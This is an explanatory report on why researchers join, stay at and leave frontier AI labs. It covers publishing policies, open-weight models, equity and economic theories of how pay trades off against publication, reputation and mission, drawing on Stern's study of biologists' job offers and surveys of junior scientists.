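# Why Researchers Join, Stay at and Leave AI Labs: Publishing, Public Models, Mission and Pay

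## AI labs, their research jobs and what outsiders can see

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable at the time. A model is a program that learns from data. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers in the model, called parameters or weights, until it produces useful text, code or images. Few researchers and engineers have trained models at the largest scale, and the labs compete for them with pay, computing power, the chance to publish, famous products and a stated mission. Economists, recruiters and journalists who follow this competition want to know why people choose one lab over another, and why they stay or leave.

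Universities started the field of AI but rarely train the largest models. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), a study of academic and industrial AI research, cites earlier findings that companies produced all ten of the largest models in 2023. Companies have more money, more chips and large private datasets. A researcher who wants to work on the most capable models therefore has only a few possible employers.

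### The main employers

Four American companies dominate this labour market at the end of 2026. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which began in London, is the Google division behind Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released the Llama models and later set up a "superintelligence" group under Alexandr Wang. Smaller companies, such as Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab and former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, recruit the same people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (summer 2026) reports that these rivals also invest in one another, buy one another's services and rely on the same cloud providers. In one month that summer, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

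The two independent companies have grown fast. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's filing for a share listing. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Tetley (2026) attributes that plan to a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources. Both companies' totals include sales, legal and policy staff, so the technical staff who build or study models, whom this competition mostly concerns, are a smaller group.

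Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams sit inside far larger companies, so the parent company's headcount doesn't indicate how many people work in them. Their leadership has also been changing. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Google's AI leadership shake-up puts Gemini execution and research retention under pressure* that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years and that Demis Hassabis was stepping back from day-to-day control of DeepMind.

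### Research jobs

Research scientists choose questions and design experiments that might answer them. In Google DeepMind's 2026 job advertisement *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning, DeepMind*, the first duty is to propose new research directions and pursue them by forming and testing hypotheses. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and strengthening whatever scores well.) For *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind preferred a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent practical experience. It also valued judgment about baselines (existing methods that a new one has to beat), ablations (repeat experiments with one component removed) and what is worth testing.

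Jobs with the same title can involve very different amounts of public work. In mid-2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a senior research scientist in Canada and listed writing papers for the research community as the first duty. In its advertisement *Research Scientist, Agent Post-Training, DeepMind*, the expected result is instead "direct impact in Gemini post-training", the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. A scientist in that job may improve a very widely used product without publishing a paper.

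Research engineers turn ideas into working experiments. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Education*, an advertisement from early 2026, describes them as the "bridge between ambitious research ideas and functional, large-scale systems". They work alongside research scientists and build the infrastructure, models and tools the research needs. For this post, DeepMind asked for exceptional programming skill and a master's degree or equivalent experience.

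Anthropic draws the line between research and engineering jobs less sharply. On its November 2026 careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it states that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers a lot of engineering. About half of its technical staff have doctorates, and about half had no machine learning experience before they arrived. On an older page, *Join the team*, it said that research and engineering hires all share the title "Member of Technical Staff". Both pages are recruiting material, and Anthropic has an interest in telling engineers that they will get credit. Outsiders can partly check its claim that every Anthropic paper has engineers among the authors, often in first place, because the author lists are public.

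Infrastructure engineers keep training runs going. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a faulty machine or a slow step wastes a lot of money. The job in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* includes making the company's computing cluster more reliable for big jobs and improving throughput, the amount of work the machines finish in a given time. The openings on Anthropic's *Join our team* include one for a "TPU Kernel Engineer", who writes the low-level programs that carry out single operations on Google's AI chips, and others for engineers who build research tools and data platforms.

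The Tokens post has a research title but is largely infrastructure work. Job titles overlap so much that a public profile often doesn't show whether its owner invents methods, runs experiments or repairs clusters. This makes it harder to use such profiles to count how many researchers moved where.

### Four kinds of visibility

The labels "open" and "closed", which commentators tend to use for AI labs, cover four situations that differ in what an outsider can inspect and in whether individuals are named on the work.

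Outsiders learn the most about individual researchers from published papers with named authors. The standard example is *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), in which eight researchers at or linked to Google, including Shazeer, described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Anyone could read the method, try it and see who had devised it. Labs also use papers to attract applicants. An Anthropic job advertisement for its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, lists the team's notable publications. Anthropic also runs a fellowship programme that funds and mentors newcomers to AI research, with the goal of a public output such as a paper. It reports that over 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers. The fellows work mainly with openly available models and public services, so they can publish with less risk of exposing the company's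 own methods.

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can test it, modify it and build on it, which gives them much stronger evidence of its quality than a company's announcement would. They do not necessarily learn what data went into it or how the training worked, so Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, called the Llama family only "partially" open-source. The weights also do not show which member of a large team solved which problem.

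An AI lab's product can be widely known even though outsiders cannot see how it was made. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports more than 9 million paying business users of ChatGPT, none of whom can see the parameters of the model they use. Customers who send requests to a model through an interface called an API cannot see its parameters, code or training method either. Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, Claude Developer Platform (Backend)* is a job advertisement for engineers to build the platform around the Claude API, which other companies use to make their own applications. An engineer on that team can point to a service that many programmers know. Those programmers can judge how well the service works, but they cannot tell what that engineer contributed.

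Outsiders cannot see internal work. If an infrastructure engineer at Anthropic makes the cluster fail less often, the next model may arrive sooner or cost less to train, but nobody outside the company will know why. Only colleagues and managers can vouch for the engineer's work.

A single employer usually offers all or most of these, depending on the team. Anthropic told Albergotti that it would publish all of its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities, meaning what makes models more powerful, for competitive reasons. An engineer on its alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended, can expect to contribute "ideas, figures, and writing" to papers, blog posts and talks, according to the job advertisement. A colleague who works on training speed probably can't expect to contribute to publications about that work.

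Papers and software also bring credit from different audiences. Houssard sampled about 9,250 entries from four areas of AI on Papers with Code, a website that matched papers with their code. Academic and industrial researchers both wrote papers and code, but their practices differed greatly. In Houssard's account, academics treat code mostly as a means to a publication, whereas industrial researchers earn standing in technical circles from the code itself. Mixed teams did better with both papers and code than purely academic or purely industrial teams, though this is a correlation and may partly reflect companies' greater resources. Every entry in the sample had a public paper, so the study doesn't cover secret products or internal work.

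### From open publication to selective disclosure

In the 2010s technology companies hired academics with larger salaries and, as Albergotti recounts, a promise that they could go on publishing. Geoffrey Hinton went to Google and Yann LeCun to Facebook, and they and their colleagues published papers that shared with universities what they had learned using corporate computing power. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went to NeurIPS, a leading academic conference, to announce the company's research unit, FAIR. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), an essay by four directors of a Stanford University AI institute, describes the result as a flywheel in which researchers released papers, code and data, others improved them, students learned from them, and companies turned the advances into products. Free programming tools such as Google's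 TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch were part of this exchange. Companies also benefited from research they had not done themselves, as OpenAI did when it built its GPT models on the transformer that Google had published.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the commercial race that followed gave companies a reason to share less of their research. By February 2024, Albergotti reported, leading companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Google had disclosed little about how Gemini worked, and OpenAI very little about its most advanced models; Meta was the exception. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford HAI, told Albergotti that big companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked, so "selective disclosure" describes the change better than "secrecy". By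 October 2025 Google DeepMind had added six-month embargoes on some papers, and Meta had announced deep cuts to FAIR. Stanford HAI attributes the decline in openness to commercial pressure, though its directors want more money and computing power for universities and so have a stake in calling it a loss. There is also a safety argument for withholding at least the model weights. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher quoted by Albergotti, warns that malicious users can download an open model, disable its safety features and use it to cause harm.

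### Equity, vesting and non-competes

A large part of what labs offer is equity, which is pay in company shares or rights to shares, so its value depends on how the company does. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion compared with a year earlier and its cash pay rose by $510 million. The company linked both increases to its growing headcount. Shares are also easier to sell if the company is public, and of the two largest independent labs, Anthropic is now public and OpenAI is private. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, put Anthropic's value in late November at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI's at about $1.25 trillion.

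Vesting is the schedule on which promised shares become the employee's own, often over four years at American technology companies. An employee who leaves early normally gives up any shares that have not yet vested.

A non-compete is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a time. California, where all four parent companies have their headquarters, enforces almost none of these terms, but English courts may enforce those they consider reasonable.

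### Joining, staying and leaving

Researchers choose between job offers with limited knowledge of what the work will be like. Once they have joined a lab, they know the work and have colleagues, unfinished projects and perhaps unvested shares to consider when deciding whether to stay. They may leave because of illness, a quarrel or a change in the rules as easily as for a better offer. The same person can therefore have different reasons for joining, staying and leaving. A researcher might join for the mission and stay for the shares, or join because the employer promised open publication and leave when it withdraws that promise.

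In the summer of 2026, for example, Lilian Weng announced that being a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Within days, according to Axios, the news site The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Her public statement explains why she left, but not why she chose OpenAI over other labs that could have offered a focused position. A table of staff movements would show only the transfer between the two companies.

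Figures for a whole company can mislead in a similar way. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Rapid hiring could explain such a short median tenure even if few people leave. Anthropic's headcount grew about 5.6-fold in the 21 months to September 2026, which at a steady percentage rate means it doubled roughly every eight and a half months. Half the staff would then have been there for less than eight and a half months even if nobody had ever left.

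## How pay, publication and reputation trade off in economic theory

Suppose one lab offers a researcher $400,000 a year and allows publication, while another offers $450,000 and forbids it. If the jobs are otherwise identical, the right to publish is worth at least $50,000 a year to anyone who takes the lower offer. The choice alone doesn't show whether the researcher enjoys taking part in public science or expects a published paper to bring a better offer later, and these motives affect how long the person stays in different ways.

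Economists have modelled both motives, as well as employers' interest in hiding good staff from rivals and the effect of a shared mission on pay. Most of this work concerns biologists, open-source programmers, office managers or charities, so applying it to AI labs requires extra assumptions.

### The premium for giving up publication

A compensating differential is the pay difference that offsets a good or bad feature of a job. Dangerous work may pay extra for this reason, and so may research that has to stay secret. In *The Price of Silence*, a study of junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach distinguish the market-wide differential from the premium an individual scientist would require. The two can differ widely because scientists vary in how much they care about publishing.

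For example, suppose 30% of equally able researchers put no value on publishing, 50% value it at $50,000 a year and 20% value it at $200,000. Closed labs, which forbid publication, cannot tell who is in which group, so they offer everyone the same premium over the pay at open labs. They hire the researchers who care least about publishing, and the premium has to be just large enough to attract the last person they need.

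| Share of researchers that closed labs need | Value of publishing to the last person hired | Premium for everyone at closed labs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 90% | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The average researcher values publishing at $65,000 in every row, so the market premium can be well below or above the average. When closed labs need 60% of the workforce, half of their recruits receive a $50,000 premium even though they would have come without one. In a market of 1,000 researchers, increasing recruits from 600 to 900 raises the total cost of the premium from $30 million to $180 million, or $500,000 for each additional recruit.

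A small premium is therefore weak evidence that researchers don't care about publishing. It may only mean that closed labs are still hiring researchers who don't. If several large labs restrict publication at about the same time, as Albergotti reported they did after ChatGPT's release, they may run out of such researchers and have to pay much more to hire others.

The example assumes that the researchers who care least about publishing are as able as the rest. But Sauermann and Roach found that abler life scientists had a stronger preference for publishing and required more money to give it up. Some scientists regarded publishing as a burden. A closed employer can hire people who care little about publishing for less money, but it may end up with a weaker research staff.

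### Stern's model of open and closed employers

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) modeled why companies let scientists publish, accounting for differences in ability. He identified two effects, one that raises pay and one that lowers it.

The preference effect comes from a taste for science, a researcher's wish to choose problems, publish and gain recognition from peers. A company that satisfies this wish can hire the same person for less. The productivity effect comes from what the company learns when its employees take part in public science. These employees hear about discoveries before journals publish them and can better judge which ones matter. This makes the company's research more productive. Scientists may be able to bargain for part of the gain, because other open companies might hire them and their employer would have to search for replacements.

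In the model, a company first decides whether to be open (S = 1) or closed (S = 0). It then hires one researcher, whose ability is γ. Leaving out some subscripts, the main equations are:

- Value of a job to the researcher: U = α₀ + αγS + w
- Company's profit: π = γ(β₀ + βS) − w − δS
- Resulting wage: w = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α)S

Here w is the wage, α measures the taste for science, β₀ is the value of research at a closed company and β is the extra value that openness brings. The company pays a fixed cost δ to be open, which could cover conference travel or staff to approve papers. The researcher captures a share φ, between zero and one, of the productivity gain. Openness lowers the wage if the taste for science, α, exceeds the researcher's share of the gain, φβ, and raises it if φβ is larger.

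In Stern's account, abler researchers expect more from publishing because science gives most of its credit to whoever makes a discovery first, and past success brings money, students and collaborators that make further success more likely. Their employers also benefit more from their publishing, because well-regarded scientists have better access to other people's work.

Substituting the wage into the profit equation shows that openness raises profit if the company expects to hire someone whose ability exceeds δ / [(1 − φ)β + α]. Companies that can attract very able people therefore choose to be open, and the others stay closed.

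The sorting can hide the trade-off completely, as an example with invented numbers shows. If β₀ is $300,000, β $100,000, α $80,000, φ 0.4 and δ $210,000, the threshold for openness is an ability of 1.5. A company that expects a researcher of ability 1 stays closed and pays $300,000, while one that expects a researcher of ability 2 is open and pays $520,000. The abler researcher could have earned $600,000 at a closed company, and so gives up $80,000 a year to work in the open. But someone who compared only the two salaries would conclude that openness raises pay by $220,000.

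Stern solved this by comparing several job offers made to the same person, which keeps ability fixed. Among the biologists he surveyed, the pay discount for permission to publish appeared only in that comparison.

The same sorting makes it harder to tell whether openness makes a company better at research. Genentech, a biotechnology company, treated its scientists much as a university biology department would, while an executive at another drug company asked, "why should I let my people publish?" If the open company discovers more, it may have learned from outsiders, but it may also have hired abler scientists or used the savings from lower wages to hire more scientists. The same explanations could apply to an AI lab that publishes a lot and builds strong models.

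Scientists in Stern's model differ only in ability, not in preferences, so the model cannot produce the steps in the table above. Stern also treats the right to publish and the freedom to choose projects as one package, but a lab can offer either without the other. It might let researchers publish papers on projects that managers choose, or let them choose their own projects but require the work to stay inside the company.

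A 2008 model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein isolates researchers' freedom to choose their own strategy. Williams (2015) explains the model in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Researchers dislike following a strategy they would not have picked. If this bothers a researcher as much as losing $100,000, and there is a 70% chance that the company will choose the strategy the researcher prefers, the company must pay an average premium of $30,000 (30% of $100,000). In return, it can direct everyone to the most profitable work. The more valuable the final product, the earlier in a line of research it makes sense to move from academic freedom to company direction. A lab that takes control of projects as its products become more valuable would fit this prediction, whatever its publication policy.

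### Publication as an investment in later pay

A researcher with no taste for science may still accept less pay to publish, because publications can prove their ability to future employers. Economists call this motive career concerns. In Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), a worker's contract contains no bonus for results. Employers pay what they expect the worker to produce based on past performance, so good work today raises later wages. Holmstrom calls this link an "implicit contract".

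Workers have a reason to impress the market, which can help or harm their current employer. Holmstrom points out that a worker cares about the return on a reputation while the company cares about financial returns, and that the two may be only weakly related. For example, a researcher might spend extra months on a paper that rivals will admire when the lab would have preferred a faster training run. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects mathematical errors in Holmstrom's model and confirms that its results remain qualitatively the same.

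The corrected part of the model assumes that ability and random error in performance both follow normal, bell-shaped distributions. Employers who see one result, and allow for the effort they expected, then update their estimate of a worker as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

The weight k is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and error. Suppose employers value a researcher at $500,000 a year and then see work that suggests $900,000. If ability and error vary equally, k is one half and the estimate rises to $700,000. If the researcher did equally good work as one of many people on a secret project, outsiders would find it much harder to judge the researcher's ability. If the error variance were then nine times the variance of ability, k would be one tenth and the estimate would rise only to $540,000.

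In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) use career concerns to explain why skilled programmers contribute unpaid work to software whose code anyone can read. These programmers give up time they could spend on their own jobs or studies, but may get better job offers or easier access to venture capital in return. They may also enjoy recognition from other programmers, which Lerner and Tirole call ego gratification. Lerner and Tirole find the career benefits and ego gratification "hard-to-distinguish" and group them as a signalling incentive.

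This incentive is stronger when the relevant audience can see the performance, when effort makes a large difference to performance and when performance is informative about talent. Open code fits these conditions well because other programmers can see what each person contributed, how hard the problem was and whether the solution was clever. Users of a closed program can judge only roughly how well its parts work, and they cannot tell how much a programmer's results owed to a supervisor's advice or interference.

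Some kinds of open work do more for a reputation than others. Lerner and Tirole expect programmers to have little reputational incentive to provide technical support or make software easy for ordinary users, because other programmers are not the main audience for that work. Open-source contributions are also weak evidence of whether someone can work well in a large, centrally managed team, which is how companies build many commercial products. A researcher's solo project may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would work on a frontier model.

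A popular project offers a larger audience, so programmers have a reason to join projects they expect others to join. Lerner and Tirole note that the same project could succeed or fail depending on those expectations. By the same logic, a lab or an open-weight model could attract researchers partly because they expect their peers to be watching it, even if a less famous alternative is just as interesting technically.

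Lerner and Tirole relied on four case studies, which cannot show how often contributors benefit. Spiegel summarises a study by Hann and colleagues that followed three projects at Apache, an open-source organisation, from 1998 to 2002. Programmers who contributed more did not earn more as a result. Programmers who reached a higher rank in Apache's merit-based system earned 13% to 27% more, depending on the rank, after the researchers accounted for work and programming experience. Recognition from informed peers seems to have been a better signal than the amount of work, though higher-ranked programmers may have been more able in ways that the study did not measure.

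Blatter and Niedermayer modelled the choice between high-visibility and low-visibility jobs. They point out that talented workers' higher productivity raises both the value of signalling their ability and its cost. An excellent engineer has the most to show the market, but may also give up the most money by declining a secret, commercially valuable project.

Career concerns alone can account for a large pay cut. Suppose a researcher gives up $100,000 to work at an open lab, and the resulting papers raise the chance of a later $400,000 gain by 25 percentage points. The expected gain is $100,000, so even someone with no taste for science would break even. If the gain arrives three years later and the researcher discounts future money at 10% a year, the expected gain is worth about $75,000 today, and the papers would have to raise the chance by about 33 percentage points to make up for the pay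 cut. A researcher who dislikes risk would need a larger increase.

A taste for science, career concerns or both could explain why researchers accept lower pay for jobs that let them publish. Williams makes this point about Stern's preference effect, and Stern anticipated it. He argued that career concerns could not fully explain the discount because scientists' incomes rise slowly and prizes such as the Nobel come very late. He also used the biologists' rankings of how each job would affect their careers to separate the two motives. His argument about incomes is less convincing for AI researchers, who can receive a much larger offer from a rival within a few years.

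Wanting recognition is also different from wanting openness. Sauermann and Roach suggest that scientists who publish for recognition may accept patents instead if their peers come to respect patents. Someone who wants the results to be public would not accept that substitute. By the same reasoning, named credit on a famous model might satisfy an AI researcher who wants recognition, even if the lab kept the method secret.

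### Why an employer may hide good staff

An employer knows more about its staff than its rivals do, and may profit from keeping that knowledge private. In Waldman's *Job Assignments, Signalling, and Efficiency* (1984), only the current employer sees directly how able a worker is. Other companies see the worker's job and treat it as a signal of ability, so they infer from a promotion that the worker is worth bidding for.

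Suppose a researcher produces $600,000 of value a year in a junior post and would produce $800,000 in a senior one. Rivals would pay $500,000 for a typical junior researcher and $750,000 for a senior one. If the lab matches those offers, it makes $100,000 from the researcher in the junior post and only $50,000 after a promotion. So it keeps the researcher in the junior post, even though the promotion would add $200,000 of value a year.

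In the original model, as summarised by DeVaro and Waldman (2007) in *The Signaling Role of Promotions*, rivals raise their offers to people who get promoted, so employers give large pay rises with promotions and promote too few people. This distortion is smaller if workers have skills that are useful mainly to their present employer. If knowledge of the lab's own systems raised the researcher's output there by 30% in both posts, the promotion would add $260,000 to the value of their output and $250,000 to their pay, so the lab would promote them.

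DeVaro and Waldman tested the idea with 20 years of records on managers at one medium-sized financial company. They reasoned that outsiders learn less from the promotion of someone with an advanced degree, because they already expect that person to be able. Employers should therefore be less reluctant to promote such people and should need to give them smaller pay rises. After allowing for performance and other differences, managers with a bachelor's degree were about 20% less likely to be promoted than those with a master's. Their percentage pay rise on promotion was over 70% larger. The pay prediction did not clearly hold for people whose education ended at high school. Several other explanations fitted the records less well, but the evidence comes from a single company in another industry.

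Milgrom and Oster (1987), in *Job Discrimination, Market Forces, and the Invisibility Hypothesis*, used similar reasoning to explain discrimination. They hypothesized that outside employers have trouble discovering the skills of disadvantaged workers until a promotion makes those workers visible. Even without prejudice, employers can then profit by leaving talented people from these groups in low-level jobs. As a result, disadvantaged workers earn less on average and win fewer promotions than others with the same education and ability.

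If the theory extends to AI labs, a named paper or a public technical talk works like a promotion, because rivals can learn from it who did good work. A lab that withholds papers protects its methods, but it may also keep down the outside offers its less famous staff receive. Uniform job titles could have a similar effect. If everyone from a new recruit to a leading scientist is a "member of technical staff", as Anthropic's older careers page described, rivals learn little from the title, even if the lab chose it to give engineers and researchers equal standing.

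Hiding a researcher's work has less effect if rival labs already know the researcher is able, for example from a famous earlier paper. An engineer who maintains a lab's computing cluster may have no public record. Evidence later in this report on how labs credit such work bears on whether this lowers engineers' pay. Recruits who expect a lab to hide their work may also ask for more money at the start, which reduces what the lab gains from hiding it.

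Managers may also hide staff from each other. Haegele's *Talent Hoarding in Organizations* studied one large firm where three-quarters of managers admitted to hoarding workers. They hoarded more when talent was visible. Low movement out of a team may therefore reflect its manager's behaviour as well as the team's appeal.

### Pay at an employer with a mission

Researchers may also accept less money because they want their employer's work to succeed. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models employers and workers who care about a mission, defined as a feature of a project that makes them value its success beyond the money they receive. Its main examples are schools, hospitals and charities, but it notes that matching workers and employers by mission also matters at companies like the Body Shop, a cosmetics retailer that opposed animal testing.

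In the model a project either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses effort e, which equals the probability of success and has a personal cost of e²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a low fixed wage and a bonus b for success. If the worker also values success at θ for its own sake, the best choice of effort is:

e = b + θ

An employer can pay a smaller bonus to a worker who cares about the mission. Suppose the worker has no attractive job elsewhere, and success is worth V to the employer and θ to the worker. The most profitable bonus for the employer is then (V − θ)/2, or zero if the worker values success more than the employer does. For example, let V be 0.6, in millions of dollars. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of $300,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker who values the mission at $200,000 gets a bonus of $200,000 and succeeds 40% of the time.

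Competition changes the calculation. If the worker has a good outside offer, the employer must match its overall value, and the bonus becomes:

b = √[2(u − w)] − θ

Here u is the value of the outside offer and w is the fixed wage. If the outside offer means that someone with no interest in the mission requires a bonus of $500,000, a worker who values the mission at $200,000 will accept $300,000. When rivals raise their offers, the employer with a mission has to raise its pay too, but it can still pay this worker $200,000 less than it would pay someone with no interest in the mission. Employees at a mission-driven lab can therefore earn large salaries and still care about the mission.

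The wage discount depends on how well the employer's mission matches the worker's. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a worker who cares strongly about one mission may get little from working on another. Two AI researchers might both say they are committed to safety, while one wants to build the most capable model first and the other wants companies to slow down. The same lab could get a discount from the first researcher and none from the second. If the employer can commit to a mission in advance, the best choice in the model is sometimes a compromise between what the employer and the worker want, because the worker then needs a smaller bonus.

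An employer that changes its mission after hiring people loses some of this advantage. Besley and Ghatak suggest that non-profit status or a board of trustees may help reassure recruits that the mission will last. They also say that people who joined for one mission may resist useful changes to it. In a lab, attachment to the mission, which ordinarily lowers pay, could lead a group of researchers to resign after a change of direction.

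### Predictions that separate the explanations

These explanations can all be true at once, and a lab's staff will include people with different motives. But the explanations lead to different predictions about pay and movement.

| Explanation | Prediction about pay | Prediction about work or movement |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for science | The same person accepts less at an open lab, even late in a career | People who leave prefer other open labs |
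| Shared productivity gains | The same person may earn more at an open lab | Research gets worse if the lab cuts itself off from outside science |
| Career concerns | The discount for publishing is largest while a reputation is still uncertain | After a success, people get a raise or leave, including for closed labs |
| Hidden staff | Little-known staff earn less than equally able, well-known staff | Outside offers increase once the work becomes visible |
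| Shared mission | The discount appears where the person and the lab want the same thing | Departures increase after the mission changes |

Sauermann and Roach suggest that scientists who accept lower pay so they can publish may keep accepting it if they value openness, but may later demand higher wages or move elsewhere if they publish to build a reputation. If career concerns dominate, then people who publish successful work should leave sooner than similar colleagues who do not, unless their employer raises their pay.

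Rival labs learn about a researcher from a good paper, whatever the reason for writing it, so a researcher with a strong taste for science will receive more offers, just as one building a reputation will. A higher departure rate among published researchers therefore wouldn't show which motive they had. Where they go is better evidence. A researcher who published to build a reputation should be willing to take a higher-paid job at a closed lab, while one who values publishing for its own sake should require an extra premium to do so, or choose another open lab. Departures also depend on the current lab's pay, because a lab that matches every outside offer might lose nobody even if its researchers care only about their careers.

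Low turnover among engineers with no public record is similarly ambiguous. They may stay because they like the work or believe in the mission, or because rivals do not know whom to approach. Under the theory of hidden staff, their outside offers and pay should rise if the lab starts naming them on technical reports, while engineers who were already well known should see little change.

A new restriction on publishing offers another way to test these theories. Career-concerns theory predicts the largest response from early-career researchers, who still have the most to prove. In Stern's model, the taste for science grows with ability, so established scientists should also object strongly, even though another paper would add little to their reputations. Because established scientists get more job offers even without a restriction, a fair test would compare each group's departure rate with its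 own rate before the restriction.

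## What scientists give up in pay to publish, from job offers and surveys

Economists have tested the predictions about pay mainly on scientists outside AI. Stern collected job offers to biologists and found that offers allowing publication paid roughly a fifth less than offers to the same person that didn't. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked doctoral candidates what pay they would want from hypothetical employers. The median candidate wanted 18% more to give up publishing, but about a quarter would have given it up for no extra pay.

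### Stern's biologists

The biologists in Stern's study were looking for permanent research jobs in 1998 and 1999. He reached them through two job fairs, a website where biologists posted their CVs, and four American research institutions where their postdoctoral funding was running out. All had doctorates and were interested in jobs outside universities. They filled in a form for each offer, nearly always before starting the job they accepted. The form covered salary, bonus, stock options, equipment and whether they would be allowed to publish in refereed journals.

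The survey collected 223 offers from 107 biologists. Stern dropped jobs that involved no research, such as management consulting, and people with only one offer. That left 66 people with 166 offers, about 2.5 each. Companies made 68 of these offers, including 28 from start-ups. Universities made 55, including temporary postdoctoral posts. Medical centres and government laboratories made the rest. The average salary offered was about $62,000.

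Stern also asked the biologists to rank their own offers. Of the 53 who did, 26 ranked their best-paid offer first for its effect on their career, but only 16 ranked it first for freedom to choose projects. The best-paid jobs mostly ranked well for career advancement, which suggests that people did not accept low pay at open employers mainly to advance their careers.

### The discount for the same person

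For the salary figures, Stern used a regression that gives each biologist a separate baseline:

ln(salary) = person's baseline + θ × (permission to publish) + other features of the job + error

Permission equals 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if not. The baseline accounts for everything that stays the same across one person's offers, such as talent, training and reputation, so the coefficient θ depends only on differences between the same person's open and closed offers. Because the equation uses the logarithm of salary, a θ of −0.27 means that open jobs pay about 24% less, which Stern rounds to 25%.

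| Comparison in the 1999 version | θ | Standard error | Pay at open jobs relative to closed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people's offers, no baselines | +0.03 | 0.18 | 3% higher |
| Same person's offers | −0.27 | 0.11 | 24% lower |
| Also allowing for promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | −0.24 | 0.10 | 21% lower |
| Also allowing for type of employer | −0.18 | 0.10 | 16% lower |
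| As above, non-academic offers only | −0.14 | 0.08 | 13% lower |

Without the baselines, the discount disappears, because baselines vary so much between biologists that they can easily hide a discount of about 20%. A biologist at the 75th percentile could expect offers nearly 40% higher than the median biologist, and one at the 25th percentile nearly 40% lower, although all of them had doctorates.

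The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the 24% discount runs from about 5% to 38%. For non-academic offers, which are the most relevant to AI labs, it runs from a 26% discount to a 2% premium. About 91% of the offers allowed publishing, so only about ten did not. Because the method compares offers made to the same biologist, the direct evidence on permission to publish comes from at most about ten biologists who had offers of both kinds.

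Permission to publish is also hard to separate from other freedoms. Jobs that let biologists continue their postdoctoral research offered the same person about 22% less pay, though this fell to about 10% after Stern allowed for other features of the offer and the type of employer. He then put permission to publish, incentives to publish, continued research and access to modern equipment into a single regression. The discount for permission shrank to 6%, well within the margin of error, while the discount for continuing one's research was 16%. Stern concludes that permission and incentives to publish matter jointly but that his data cannot separate them. Some of the 25% discount for permission to publish may therefore be pay that scientists gave up to continue their own research.

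Other features of the jobs could also explain some of the gap. A closed employer in an expensive city would have to pay more regardless of its publication policy, and the 1999 regressions do not adjust for location. Stern also had to assume that open and closed employers were equally well informed about candidates and made equally serious offers.

Stern calculated that if open companies pay 20% less and salaries make up two-thirds of research spending, they can employ nearly 15% more scientists of the same ability for the same money. Earlier studies of drug companies had found that science-oriented companies were about 40% more productive in research. Stern estimated that cheaper labour could account for about 40% of that advantage.

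### The 2004 article

Stern's revised version, published in 2004, again found a negative relationship between pay and openness only with the person-level baselines. According to Williams, it used 164 offers to 66 people and added an index that combined permission to publish, incentives to publish and the freedom to continue earlier research. Without the baselines, the relationship was again small, positive and statistically insignificant. With them and other controls, the coefficient was −0.19, which Williams describes as a discount of about 20%, though the exact conversion is 17%.

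The change from 25% to 20% is probably a smaller revision than it seems. The 1999 headline figure comes from the simplest same-person comparison, and with a full set of controls the corresponding coefficient was already −0.18. But Williams does not specify which measure of openness produced the −0.19, so it may not be exactly comparable to the −0.18.

The later version also tested some of the assumptions. The discount would be misleading if open employers had made many low offers that nobody took seriously, but Williams reports that accepted and rejected offers were comparable. People with one offer also looked similar to people with several, so the main sample was probably not an elite group. These checks make the discount more believable, but it is still based on a small number of closed offers.

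### The price doctoral candidates put on publishing

Surveys can include people who would never apply for a closed job. In the first version of their study, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest pay at which they would accept various industrial research jobs. The imaginary employers differed in the publishing they allowed, but the jobs were otherwise the same. The premium a scientist requires to take a closed job is the difference between their answers for the closed and open jobs. As in Stern's method, each scientist serves as their own comparison.

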